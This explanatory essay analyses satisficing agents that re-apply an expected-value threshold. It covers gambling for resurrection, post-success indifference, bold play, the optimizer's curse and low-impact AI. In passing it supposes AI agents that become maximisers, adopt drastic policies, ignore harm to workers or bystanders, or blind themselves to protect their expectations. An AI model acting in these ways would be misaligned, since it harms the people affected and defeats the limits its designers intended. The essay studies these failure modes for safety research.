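# Gambling for resurrection and post-success indifference in agents that re-check an expected-value threshold

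## Threshold agents and repeated checks

A threshold agent accepts any option whose expected value reaches a fixed level, even if a better one is available. This rule is one version of satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for what is good enough instead of searching for the best. Simon combined the words "satisfy" and "suffice" to form the term (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015, *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*). Psychologists, economists, ecologists and engineers have since adopted the idea, but they do not all mean the same rule by it.

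The threshold rule is simple for a single decision. Difficulties appear when the agent applies the same threshold to a later decision, after some of the uncertainty has resolved. By then, events may have made the threshold hard to reach or put the agent far above it.

### Lotteries and the acceptance rule

In decision theory, a lottery is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Its expected value is the average of those outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a lottery that gives 100 points if a fair coin lands heads and 40 points if it lands tails has an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × 40 = 70 points.

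The points could be money, paperclips or units of utility, which measure how much the decision-maker values an outcome. Choosing by expected value is a special case of choosing by expected utility, as *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (2013) notes, so u can stand for any of these quantities and E[u] for its expected value.

Conditional expected value is the same average, recomputed after the agent learns something. In the example, it is 100 given heads and 40 given tails. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, is the original expected value of 70. For any lottery and any news, the expected value beforehand equals the probability-weighted average of the possible conditional expected values.

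A threshold agent has a fixed number t and accepts any lottery that passes the check E[u] ≥ t. With t = 50, the coin lottery passes by 20 points.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), defined a satisficer as an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level. In his example, utility is linear in paperclips and the target is 9. An agent that is 90% sure it has built ten paperclips has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9, even if it counts the remaining 10% as no paperclips, so it stops. It doesn't build more or keep recounting the paperclips to raise its confidence above 90%. Because the target is for an average, the agent stops even though it may have no paperclips in one case out of ten.

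### The tie-break rule and the fallback rule

The condition E[u] ≥ t determines which options pass, but not which one the agent chooses. Often several options pass, and the agent's behaviour depends on a tie-break rule. Sometimes no option passes, and it depends on a fallback rule. Armstrong's definition includes neither rule.

The missing tie-break rule soon came up in the comments on his post. One commenter imagined a choice between 20 paperclips for certain and a 90% chance of an astronomically large number of them, and thought a satisficer would obviously prefer the certain 20. A reply pointed out that both options clear a target of 9, so the agent is indifferent and needs another rule to choose between them. Armstrong's own worry, that an agent able to rewrite itself could become a maximiser, has the same source. A maximiser does at least as well by expected utility, so it also clears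 the level, and the acceptance rule gives the agent no reason to reject that option.

Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an encyclopedia entry on AI systems that do not push their goals to extremes, gives the example of an AI whose task is to produce at least one pink car. Utility is 1 if such a car exists and 0 otherwise, and the AI may carry out any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. This threshold allows moderate policies, but it also allows a policy that achieves 0.99999999, however drastic its methods.

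Some researchers have supplied the missing rules, mostly for bandit problems, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) describes two such learners. The simpler one takes the option with the highest average so far if at least one option reaches the level, and otherwise chooses at random. The other scores each option by multiplying the number of times it has tried the option by the option's average reward minus the level. It uses this formula whether or not any option reaches the level. In the paper's example, option A has averaged 0.4 over seven trials and option B has averaged 0.6 over two. If the level is 0.3, both options exceed it, the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, and the learner picks A, which is better tested but has the lower average. If the level is 0.7, both fall short,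 the scores are −2.1 and −0.2, and the learner picks B, which is less tested.

A fallback rule can matter a great deal when no option can ever meet the level. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) ran the second of these learners on eight options with success rates drawn at random between 0 and 1, and set the level at 1.0, which no option could be expected to meet. The learner never stopped exploring. Averaged over 1,000 simulations, its accumulated loss relative to always choosing the best option grew linearly, while a version that lowered its level in response to evidence lost less. They also compared a method from Michel and Ortner that falls back on optimistic estimates, favouring options whose reward could still plausibly be high.

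These fallbacks suit an agent that is still learning, because an unfamiliar option may be better than it looks. An agent that already knows the probabilities would learn nothing by experimenting. It could take the option with the highest expected value, as another commenter on Armstrong's post suggested, or refuse every option. Reverdy and colleagues avoid the question by assuming that at least one option is good enough.

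### Two rules that resemble the threshold rule

Discussions of satisficing often confuse the threshold rule with two other rules that combine a number t with uncertain outcomes. These rules give different answers and are prone to different errors.

A probability target is the rule of maximising the chance that the outcome is at least t, regardless of the size of any surplus or shortfall. It is equivalent to maximising expected utility when utility is 1 for outcomes of at least t and 0 for the rest. In Arbital's pink car example, an agent following this rule would convert all reachable matter into pink cars if doing so made it slightly more probable that at least one car is pink.

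Reverdy and colleagues formally separate the two ideas. In one version of their problem, an option is satisfying if its mean reward reaches a threshold. In the other, an option is satisfying if the probability that the reward actually received reaches the threshold is at least a set minimum. A pure probability target would maximise that probability instead. They argue that the appropriate version depends on timing. An animal that needs a certain amount of food per day and makes many small foraging choices can go by the mean, because the small rewards add up. If the day's food depends on one choice, the mean is a poor guide to whether the animal will eat.

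Their formula for rewards that follow a bell curve also shows how differently the two rules treat risk. The chance of reaching t is Φ((m − t)/σ), where m is the mean, σ is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose t = 50 and two made-up options both have a mean of 40. The chance of reaching 50 is about 2% with a standard deviation of 5 and about 31% with a standard deviation of 20, so a probability target favours the wider spread. If both means are 60, the chances are about 98% and 69%, so it favours the narrower spread. A threshold agent rejects both options in the first pair and accepts both in the second, because its check depends only on the mean. Any taste for long shots that it displays must therefore come from which lotteries with a high enough mean happen to be on offer.

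Under capped utility, an agent cuts off the value of each outcome at t, then maximises the expected value. Armstrong sets this case aside in a parenthesis, noting that a satisficer content with a level of utility, rather than expected utility, is simply a maximiser with a bounded utility function. His paperclip agent would not stop under this rule. With t = 9, ten paperclips count as 9, so a 90% chance of them scores 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and recounting to become more certain would raise the score.

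One commenter expressed the difference in two formulas. An agent that uses min(E[u], t) averages over all outcomes, including enormous ones, and then caps the average at t. An agent that uses E[min(u, t)] caps each outcome at t before averaging. The commenter's example was a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ probability of yielding 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. Its expected value is 10, which satisfies a threshold agent with a target of 9. If each outcome is capped first, the gamble is worth only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the agent makes nine paperclips instead.

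E[min(u, t)] never exceeds min(E[u], t), because a capped outcome is never larger than either t or the original outcome. The gap between them can be almost as large as t. An agent that maximises min(E[u], t) is indifferent among options that pass the threshold, since they all tie at t. If no option passes, the agent falls back on the one with the highest expected value, whereas the bare acceptance rule does not rank options below t.

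The following constructed lotteries, scored at t = 50, show how far the three rules diverge.

| Lottery | E[u] | Passes the check? | Chance of at least 50 | E[min(u, 50)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 for certain | 50 | yes | 100% | 50 |
| 100 on heads, 40 on tails | 70 | yes | 50% | 45 |
| 40 for certain | 40 | no | 0% | 40 |
| 100 on heads, 0 on tails | 50 | yes | 50% | 25 |
| 60,000 with probability 1 in 1,000, otherwise 0 | 60 | yes | 0.1% | 0.05 |

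A threshold agent accepts every lottery in the table except the certain 40. Capped utility ranks the certain 40 well above the two lotteries that may yield nothing. The probability target ranks it last and ranks the two coin lotteries equally, although one guarantees 40 points and the other could yield nothing.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to value additional resources less the more they have, so that they would choose a sure $40 over a 50% chance of $100. Capped utility is an abrupt version of this idea, in which resources count fully up to the cap and not at all above it. Both approaches adjust the value of each outcome before averaging. A threshold agent with t = $50 averages the dollar amounts themselves and makes the opposite choice, because the 50% chance has an expected value of exactly $50, which meets the threshold, and the sure $40 falls short.

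### Applying the threshold again

The earlier coin, which gives 100 on heads and 40 on tails, is worth 70, so an agent with t = 50 accepts this plan. In this version, after the coin lands but before collecting the points, the agent may either keep the result or exchange it for another lottery.

An agent that re-checks applies the same threshold t after the toss, using the expected value conditional on the result. Before the toss it required E[u] ≥ 50. Now it requires E[u | heads] ≥ 50 or E[u | tails] ≥ 50, depending on how the coin landed. After heads, keeping the 100 points passes, but so does any exchange with an expected value of at least 50, and the acceptance rule does not distinguish between them. After tails, keeping the 40 points fails, so only an exchange with an expected value of at least 50 passes. If there is none, the fallback rule applies.

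The agent's goal and threshold have not changed. The plan it accepted included a sure 40 on tails, yet the second check rejects that 40. Economists and philosophers call this dynamic inconsistency. The example does not depend on an unusually strict threshold, since the plan passed with 20 points to spare. If the plan had been worth exactly 50, any news that could change the expected value would have had at least one possible result that put it below the threshold, because the conditional values have to average to 50.

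Armstrong's definition does not require an agent to re-check. A commenter on his post expected a satisficer to prefer options that would keep satisfying it, but the reply was that the agent is done once it takes an action that meets the threshold. The reply also described a stricter rule, under which the agent must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold. Such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, since its expectation cannot fall if no information arrives. In the coin example, it would refuse to look at the coin and stay at 70. A re-checking agent, by contrast, takes in new information, makes no effort to protect its future expectations, and applies the same threshold to each new decision.

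After bad news, a re-checking agent may reject every safe option and take a long shot, because only a long shot could still meet the threshold t. This is called gambling for resurrection, a term from economics for the behaviour of failing banks. After good news, the agent may treat every option worth at least t as equally acceptable, including those that risk or waste what it has just gained. This is called post-success indifference.

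## Why bad news leaves only gambles that pass the check

After tails, the agent holds 40 points, and the check asks for an option worth at least 50. Suppose the agent can keep the 40 or exchange them for one of two gambles. The three options are a constructed illustration:

- Option A is a sure 40.
- Option B is a 30% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing, which is worth 30.
- Option C is a 1% chance of 6,000 and otherwise nothing, which is worth 60.

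Four rules score these options as follows, with t = 50.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-checking threshold agent | 40, fails | 30, fails | 60, passes | C |
| Expected-value maximiser | 40 | 30 | 60 | C |
| Probability target | 0% | 30% | 1% | B |
| Capped utility | 40 | 15 | 0.5 | A |

The threshold agent gives up a sure 40 for C, which leaves it with nothing 99 times in 100. An agent with a probability target also gambles, but it chooses B, because 100 points meet the target as well as 6,000 do and B is thirty times as likely to succeed. An agent with capped utility takes the sure 40. It values the 6,000 at only 50, so C's expected utility is half a point.

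### Two senses of risk-seeking

When the threshold agent chooses C over A after bad news, it is risk-seeking only in the loose sense that it takes a gamble when it could have had something safe. A strictly risk-seeking agent will give up expected value to get a wider spread of outcomes, but choosing C gives up none, since C is worth 20 points more than A. An expected-value maximiser, which economists call risk-neutral because it ignores spread, makes the same choice.

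Changing the offers shows how the threshold agent differs from a risk-seeking one. If C were a 50% chance of 80, it would be worth 40, the same as A. A strictly risk-seeking agent would prefer this gamble to A, but the threshold agent would reject both because neither is worth 50. It would accept a sure 50 in place of the gamble. If the original C and a sure 55 were both on offer, both would pass, and the tie-break rule would decide between them because the check itself doesn't favour gambles.

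Any option that passes after tails is worth at least 10 points more than the 40 the agent gives up for it. As long as its estimates are right and its utility counts everything that matters, a re-checking agent therefore never gives up expected value for a wider spread of outcomes in order to pass. Once the threshold has ruled out the safe options, the agent acts like a maximiser, but the match is exact only when a single option passes. If the agent could also have a 1% chance of 9,000, a maximiser would take it, whereas the threshold agent might settle for C. The two also differ at t = 40, where the threshold agent could keep A but the maximiser would still take C.

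Option C is unusually favourable because it turns 40 points into 60 on average. At fair odds, a gamble that stakes 40 points has an expected value of 40, however widely its outcomes vary, so it fails the check. An agent that judges its options correctly and finds only fair or unfavourable bets therefore cannot pass the check by gambling. If an agent with only such bets gambles anyway, something besides the threshold must be the cause. It may be a fallback rule that favours reaching the target, errors in the agent's estimates, or losses that its utility does not count.

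### A fallback rule that chases the target

Without C, neither remaining option passes the check, because A has an expected value of 40 and B has 30, so the fallback rule decides. An agent that falls back on the highest expected value keeps A. An agent that falls back on the best chance of reaching t picks B, because B has a 30% chance of reaching 50 and A has none. This second agent is risk-seeking in the strict sense, since it gives up 10 points of expected value for a chance at the target. That preference comes entirely from the fallback rule.

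In a 1965 book, the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out how boldly such an agent should play. Siegrist's article *How to Gamble If You Must* presents their simplest case, the game of red and black. A gambler bets at even money, winning the amount of her stake with probability p and losing it otherwise. She plays until she reaches a goal or has nothing left.

Suppose a gambler starts with 25, wants to reach 100, and wins each even-money bet with probability p = 0.4. Under bold play, she stakes everything she has, or just what she still needs if that is less. She first bets 25. If she wins, she has 50 and bets it all, and a second win takes her to 100. Losing either bet ruins her, so she succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

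Small bets do far worse. *Ruin Probabilities for Strategies with Asymmetric Risk* (Whelan, 2025) gives a formula for a gambler who always stakes the same amount s. In this example, her chance of success is (z^(25/s) − 1) / (z^(100/s) − 1), where z = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The table shows this chance for several stakes.

| Stake | Chance of reaching 100 | Average total staked |
|---|---|---|
| Bold play | 16% | 45 |
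| 25 each time | 12% | 63 |
| 12.5 each time | 5% | 100 |
| 5 each time | 0.2% | 124 |
| 1 each time | about 6 in 100 trillion | 125 |

The last column explains the others. Siegrist shows that every bet lowers the gambler's expected fortune when p is below one half. Here she loses an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points for each point she stakes. She always finishes with 0 or 100, so her chance of success is her expected final fortune divided by 100. That is (25 − 0.2 × S)/100, where S is the average total of all her stakes. In bold play she stakes 25 for certain and another 50 with probability 0.4, so S is 45 and her chance is (25 − 9)/100 = 0.16. With stakes of 1 she makes about 125 bets on average, so her expected loss is almost all of her 25 points and she has almost no chance of success.

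Large bets help only because the game is unfavourable. If she won half the time, her chance of reaching 100 would be 25% whether she bet boldly or a point at a time. If she won 60% of the time, her chance would be above 99.99% betting a point at a time, but only 36% betting boldly.

Even in an unfavourable game, an optimal strategy can include modest bets. *Statistics and Gambling, Part 2* (Siegrist, 2025) describes strategies that do as well as bold play by aiming for the halfway mark first. At p = 0.4, a gambler with 30 points can bet 20 to try for 50 or bet all 30, and either way she reaches 100 with a probability of about 18.6%. From most starting fortunes, some optimal strategies begin with an arbitrarily small bet. By the formula for S, a small bet does no harm as long as the average total staked stays the same. Siegrist remarks that the result is surprising if one takes the law of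 large numbers to mean that small bets must let the house's edge prevail.

A limit on stakes can also make the boldest permitted bet a mistake. Schweinsberg (2018) proves in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* that always betting as much as possible is not optimal if the limit is an irrational fraction of the goal. He also explains an earlier result by Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth for games with very small winning chances. Suppose the limit is 30, the goal is 100 and the gambler holds 49. If she bets 30 and loses, three wins in a row can take her from 19 to only 98. If she bets 29 and loses, three wins in a row can take her from 20 to 100.

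Much like large stakes, lopsided prizes make ruin less likely when trades lose money on average and more likely when they make money on average. Whelan considers an investor who puts 1% of starting wealth into each trade, hopes to triple that wealth, and loses 1% of each stake on average. Ruin is 98% likely if a win pays as much as a loss costs, but 71% likely if a win pays 20 times the stake. When the average return is +1% instead, the same change in the prize raises the risk of ruin from 13% to 64%.

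Whelan adds that the best strategy in a losing game is to stay out of it. A threshold check set above 25 would also reject every way of playing, because at p = 0.4 none is worth more than the 25 points the gambler already has. A threshold agent plays boldly here only if its fallback rule is to do so.

### How small a chance can pass

When C is available again, it is the only option that passes, even though it has only a 1% chance of success. Gambles with much smaller chances can pass too. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gave the example of a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, as an objection to defining a satisficer by its expected utility.

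If utility has no upper limit, the same construction produces a gamble that meets any finite threshold t, however small the chance q of winning. A prize of t/q gives the gamble an expected value of t. With t = 50, a 1% chance needs a prize of 5,000, and a one-in-a-million chance needs a prize of 50 million.

In the commenter's example, the target is nine paperclips and the agent can simply make nine, so a cautious tie-break rule would avoid the gamble. Bad news can make the safe option fail the check. Suppose the agent loses some of its wire and can now make only eight paperclips. Making eight fails the check and the astronomical gamble passes, so a tie-break rule can't prevent the gamble because no other option passes.

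Armstrong's later *Anti-Pascaline agent* proposes a design that disregards very improbable outcomes. The agent fixes a small probability ε. For each policy, it caps utility at the level that the policy has at most a probability ε of exceeding, and it treats the lowest outcomes similarly. It then maximises the expected value of this trimmed utility. With ε = 2%, option C loses its prize and is worth nothing, while A and B keep their full values. This agent would keep the 40. A threshold agent that used the trimmed values would find that no option passes, and would have to rely on its fallback rule.

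The trimming also gives different answers at different times. Before the coin toss, a plan to take C after tails has a 0.5% chance of winning the 6,000, but after tails the chance is 1%. With ε = 0.8%, the agent disregards most of the prize when it plans and counts all of it once the coin has landed. Another difficulty, raised in the comments, is that a self-driving car that ignored every risk below 1 in 10,000 would keep overtaking into oncoming traffic and have a horrific accident after 10,000 or so such manoeuvres.

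Another commenter doubted that the design was solving the right problem. A utility function should represent what someone wants, including how much risk they would accept for a large gain. Anyone who wants the agent to turn down a gamble with a high expected utility must therefore either distrust the agent's probabilities or hold values that its utility function doesn't capture. Someone replied that people's values are fairly solid for everyday events but much more tentative in extreme cases.

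The commenter's dilemma also applies to option C. If C is worth 60 and the points measure everything that matters, taking it is not a mistake by the agent's own standard, even though it usually ends badly. It is a mistake if C is not worth 60 or if the points leave out something that matters.

### Errors in the estimates

Suppose the agent has a known 40 points and considers 100 long shots, each truly worth 30. It can only estimate their values, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10. A long shot looks worth 50 or more if its error is at least two standard deviations upwards, which happens about 2.3% of the time. The chance that none of the 100 looks that good is 0.97725¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. So about 90% of the time, at least one long shot passes the check, and the agent gives up 40 points for an option worth 30.

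The more options the agent inspects, the more likely this error becomes. With only ten long shots, at least one passes about 21% of the time. The ones that pass look worth almost 54 on average, so the agent ends up about 24 points worse off than it expected.

*The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) names this effect, in which people who pick an uncertain prospect because its estimate clears a positive threshold systematically overvalue it. Marks presents it as a more general form of the better-known winner's curse in auctions and optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show how the latter affects a decision-maker who always takes the option with the highest estimate. In their simplest example, quoted in the online reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest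 estimate averages 0.85, so the decision-maker should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

A maximiser that takes its estimates at face value is therefore no safer than the threshold agent. In the example with 100 long shots, it is slightly worse off, because it abandons the known 40 as soon as any long shot is estimated at more than 40. That requires an error of only one standard deviation, which is almost certain to occur among 100 long shots.

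Overestimation does not always lead to a worse choice, though. Smith and Winkler's three alternatives are equally good, so the decision-maker loses nothing whichever one they choose. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, distinguishes overestimating a treatment from choosing the wrong one. The estimate for the treatment that looks best tends to be too high, but a decision-maker who wants to avoid regret cares only whether that treatment is the best. After tails, the agent does have something to regret, because its noisy long shots compete with an option that it knows is better.

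Bad news exposes the threshold agent to this competition. A sure 40 fails the check, so the agent has to consider the long shots, and errors in their estimated values can hurt it. It would never have considered them if the coin had left it with a sure 50 and its tie-break rule were to keep what it holds whenever that passes.

The values of long shots are also especially hard to estimate. If the agent learns the chance of winning from past trials, it needs about 21 trials to estimate B's value with a standard error of 10 points. It needs about 3,600 for C, because an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of winning changes C's value by 6 points. For the paperclip gamble, no feasible number of trials could distinguish a chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ from one of 10⁻¹⁰³, even though the gamble is worth ten paperclips at the first and a hundredth of a paperclip at the second.

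An agent can correct for the curse by considering how the true values of similar options vary and pulling each estimate towards their average. Smith and Winkler did this with a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and so did an overlapping paper a year later, as one of its authors recalls in the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026). If true values vary around 30 with a standard deviation of 10, the same as that of the estimation errors, an estimate of 54 shrinks to 42, halfway back to 30. An option then has to look worth 70 to pass, and those that pass are worth at least 50 on average.

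In the original example, every long shot is worth exactly 30. An agent that knew this would set every estimate to 30, and none of the long shots would pass the check. It would avoid the bad trade unless its fallback rule then made it pursue the target anyway.

### Losses that the utility does not count

Even an accurate expected value can mislead an agent if the quantity being averaged leaves something out. Suppose the agent loses 30 points when gamble C fails, but its utility cannot fall below zero, so the loss counts as nothing. The agent still values C at 60. With the loss included, C is worth 0.01 × 6,000 − 0.99 × 30 = 30.3, less than the sure 40. The owners of a failing bank are in a similar position, because limited liability leaves part of the losses to creditors.

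The loss may also fall on something that the agent does not measure. An agent that counts only paperclips might run a machine far beyond its safe limits for a small chance of an enormous output, even if doing so could injure workers.

Omitted losses act like estimation errors that always make an option look better than it is. After tails, an option has to look at least 10 points better than A to pass, so options with omitted losses are likely to be more common among those that pass than among those on offer. Collecting more data on the quantities the agent already counts does not correct this, and pulling estimates towards an average doesn't either if that average omits the same losses.

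One apparent remedy is to make the agent consider more goods. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one commenter observed that an agent might have to reach acceptable levels of several goods at once. A reply proposed combining these requirements into one. The agent would take the smallest surplus of any good over its required level in each outcome, and require the expected value of that smallest surplus to be positive.

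This combined check is stricter than a separate check on each good. Suppose heads leaves one good 10 points above its level and another 5 points below, and tails does the reverse. Each good is 2.5 points above its level on average, so both pass separately. The smallest surplus is −5 whichever way the coin lands, so the combined check fails. The combined check would stop some gambles that sacrifice one good for another, as long as both goods are on the agent's list.

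A commenter offered a more hopeful argument about goods missing from the agent's list. The more goods the agent has to keep at an acceptable level, the more likely a missing one is to rise and fall with one on the list. People care about hundreds or thousands of things, and the commenter doubted that an agent concerned with a large share of them could completely neglect the rest, but gave no model to support this. The argument also depends on missing goods suffering when listed ones do, which may not happen when a gamble moves its losses onto creditors or bystanders.

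## Why good news lets value-destroying gambles pass the check

After heads, the agent holds 100 points and the threshold is still 50. Suppose it has these four constructed options:

- It can keep the 100.
- It can hand over half and keep a sure 50.
- Option D is an even chance of 100 or nothing, which is worth 50.
- Option F is a 1% chance of 5,000 and otherwise nothing, which is also worth 50.

All four pass the check, although the agent loses 50 points on average in each of the three exchanges. If it hands over half its points, it loses 50 for certain. D leaves it with the points it started with half the time and with nothing the other half. F leaves it with nothing 99 times in 100.

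F would also pass after tails, where it would be a good trade, because it is worth 50 points and the agent would give up only 40. A maximiser would swap 40 points for F but not 100. The threshold check compares F only with t, which is also 50, so F passes in both branches, whatever the agent has to give up.

### Slack

Slack is the value the agent holds minus the threshold, or v − t. An exchange worth w passes when w ≥ t, or equivalently when the loss v − w is at most v − t. The slack is therefore the most expected value the agent can lose in an exchange that passes. After heads the slack is 100 − 50 = 50, and each of the three exchanges loses exactly that much expected value.

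Before the toss, the slack was 20 because the plan was worth 70. After tails, it is −10, so the agent must gain at least 10 from any exchange. The slack still averages 20 across the two branches.

The better the news, the more value the agent can waste and still pass the check. If it held 1,000 points after heads, it could lose 950 on average and still meet the threshold of 50. Armstrong remarks in *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) that people generally choose a threshold in light of the facts, such as how easy the goal is to achieve. The threshold of 50 was fairly demanding when the plan was worth 70, but it is only half of the 100 points the agent holds after heads.

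Researchers who train agents on ranked objectives use "slack" in a related sense, to mean how far a higher-ranked objective may fall short to make room for a lower-ranked one. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an approach that keeps the ranking strict by requiring very small slack values. The designer of a re-checking agent has less control over the slack, because the coin partly determines it.

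### How the other rules treat the gain

The two rules that resemble the threshold rule score the same options differently.

| Option | E[u] | Passes the check? | Chance of at least 50 | E[min(u, 50)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 100 | 100 | yes | 100% | 50 |
| Hand over half | 50 | yes | 100% | 50 |
| D | 50 | yes | 50% | 25 |
| F | 50 | yes | 1% | 0.5 |

An agent with a probability target or capped utility is indifferent between keeping 100 points and giving away half, since points above 50 don't count under either rule. It could even stake the surplus on a bet it is certain to lose. But it refuses D and F, because both put the first 50 points at risk. Of these three rules, only a threshold on expected value produces the stronger form of post-success indifference, in which the agent may stake the first 50 points as well.

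Requiring a fixed chance of success can have the same effect. An agent that requires only a 50% chance of at least 50 points is still a threshold agent, with utility 1 for success and 0 for failure, and it accepts D. An agent with the probability target avoids this because it maximises the chance of success.

### A small saving at the expense of success

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a small task called Space Traders, in which an agent delivers a shipment to another planet and returns with the payment. The agent should take as little time as possible, provided that the whole trip succeeds at least 88% of the time. On each leg it can take an indirect route that always succeeds, a direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, or a teleporter that succeeds 85% of the time.

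Once the agent has delivered the shipment, it no longer faces the risk of the outward leg. The indirect route home takes 10 units of time and the direct route averages 7.9. The teleporter is instantaneous but fails the 88% requirement. The other two routes pass, so the agent takes the direct one, which lowers its chance of success by 10 percentage points to save 2.1 units of time on average.

This choice affects the outward leg too. If the agent will return by the direct route, going out the same way gives only an 81% chance of success, and teleporting out gives less. The agent therefore learns to go out by the indirect route. The round trip succeeds 90% of the time and takes 19.9 units on average. Going out directly and returning indirectly would succeed just as often and take 14.5 units.

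Vamplew and colleagues attribute the failure to a learning method that chooses each action using only information about the current state. The right route home depends on the risk of the whole trip, including the possible outcomes in which the agent never arrives.

The tie-break in this example sensibly favors faster deliveries, but it causes trouble because it compares the routes only by time once both have passed the check. The agent would accept the same drop in the chance of success to save a hundredth of a unit of time.

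Estimation errors add to the problem. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) studied the same task in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* and found that noisy estimates critically affected whether learning was stable. If a small error makes a single-objective maximiser choose the wrong action, that action is still worth almost as much as the best one, but with a threshold, a small error can make an action pass that should have failed, and its actual results may be very different.

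Suppose F's true chance of winning is 0.9%, so it is worth 45 and should fail the check. If the agent estimates that chance from 100 past trials, a single win puts F's estimated value at 50, and F passes. At least one win occurs about 60% of the time.

### What the tie-break rules do

The threshold agent does not seek out D or F. After tails, C is the only option that passes, so the tie-break rule doesn't matter. After heads, keeping the 100 also passes, so whether the agent loses anything depends on the tie-break rule.

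One possible rule is to take the first option that passes. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi give this as the standard definition of satisficing, in which the agent explores until it finds an action above its level, then stops searching and keeps choosing that action. The agent doesn't have to examine every option, but its choice depends on the order of the search. If it considers D before it considers keeping its 100 points, it takes D. Anyone who controls the order can exploit this, for instance by asking for half the points before the agent has considered anything else.

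If the agent chooses at random among the four options, it ends with 62.5 points on average. About 37% of the time it ends with nothing, through either D or F. Adding more options worth 50 brings the average closer to 50, so the agent tends to lose all its slack. Such options are easy to construct, since any chance of winning can be paired with a large enough prize. Choosing at random does at least prevent an outsider from gaining an advantage by making the first offer.

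An agent that breaks ties by choosing the highest expected value keeps the 100, and this rule is fairly robust to errors. With the 0.9% version of F and 100 past trials, F's estimated value exceeds 100 only if at least three of the trials were wins, which happens about 6% of the time. But this tie-break makes the agent a maximiser whenever some option passes. If its fallback rule is also to take the highest expected value, the threshold never affects what it does.

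Returning to the rule of choosing the highest-value option stops the agent from taking gambles that lose expected value, but the agent will still risk what it has won on gambles that gain expected value. For example, it would exchange its 100 points for a 2% chance of 6,000, because the gamble has an expected value of 120, even though it would end with nothing 98% of the time.

In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong complains that satisficers were supposed to avoid extreme policies but do not rule them out. He proposes instead an agent that keeps its expected utility within a range. This excludes the maximiser's choice, but after heads it would require the waste. With a range of 45 to 55, keeping 100 fails, while D, F and handing over half all pass. Armstrong acknowledges that such an agent could still randomise between an extreme policy and an inefficient one. D is a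 simple mixture of this kind, since it combines keeping everything with losing everything.

A more cautious tie-break favours familiar options. One learner multiplies an option's number of trials by its average surplus over the level, which Shinriki and colleagues describe as exploiting conservatively once an option meets the level. If that learner has tried keeping the 100 ten times, the option scores 10 × 50 = 500. D and F have no surplus, so they score zero however often the learner has tried them, provided their averages are accurate. However, familiarity can outweigh value. A sure 60 that the learner has tried 100 times would score 100 × 10 = 1,000, and the learner would choose it over the 100.

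### Least effort

Many people would expect a satisficer to do as little as possible. After heads, this rule protects the 100 points only because doing nothing keeps them. If the agent had to file a claim for the points but would enter gamble D automatically, the same rule would lead it to take the gamble.

Moral philosophers discuss this idea as satisficing consequentialism, which holds that an act is permissible if its consequences are good enough, even if another act would have better ones. Slater, in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (2023), recounts an objection from Tim Mulgan. A runaway trolley carries ten people towards a cliff. Someone can stop it with a heavy sandbag and save all ten, or shoot a bystander named Bob so that his body stops it. Shooting Bob achieves about 90% of the possible good, so a theory that requires only 90% permits the murder. The theory allows the loss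 of Bob's life because the outcome still meets its threshold, much as the agent's check allows a loss of 50 points after heads.

Ben Bradley calls this kind of failure the gratuitous prevention of goodness. In *Willpower Satisficing* (2019), Chappell replies that a worse outcome is acceptable only when a good reason justifies it, such as sparing the agent too great a burden. He measures burdens in willpower and limits how much of it morality can require. The agent must do at least as much good as it could within that limit. If it chooses to exert more willpower than that, it must do as much good as it can with that effort.

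Chappell's rule handles the four options well. Keeping 100 takes no effort, and the exchanges are worse and no easier, so the rule permits none of them. It also forbids shooting Bob if pushing the sandbag is no harder.

Slater then makes the better option slightly harder. Suppose the agent isn't required to make any effort, but can produce 10 units of happiness with five units of effort, or 10,000 units with slightly more. Chappell's structure permits the agent to choose the smaller benefit, because that is the best available at that level of effort. By the same reasoning, the agent may shoot Bob if that is a little easier than moving the sandbag.

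Chappell anticipates a case close to this one. He suggests that the limit on effort should depend on the circumstances, so that nobody is permitted to do only a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount. Slater considers amendments to effort-based views and argues that they either leave similar verdicts in place or make morality too demanding again, which satisficing was adopted to avoid.

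That second difficulty matters less for an artificial agent, since its designer may have no reason to spare it effort. But with a low limit, a tiny saving in effort can still justify an enormous loss, and raising the limit makes the agent more like a maximiser.

### Least change to the world

Another tie-break is to choose the option that changes the world least. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) look for a general definition of low impact that would keep even a powerful AI with a simple goal from modifying the world extensively. After heads, keeping the 100 seems to have the least impact, but that depends on what the designer compares it with. If the comparison is with what would have happened without the agent, and someone else would then have received the points, keeping them is itself a large change.

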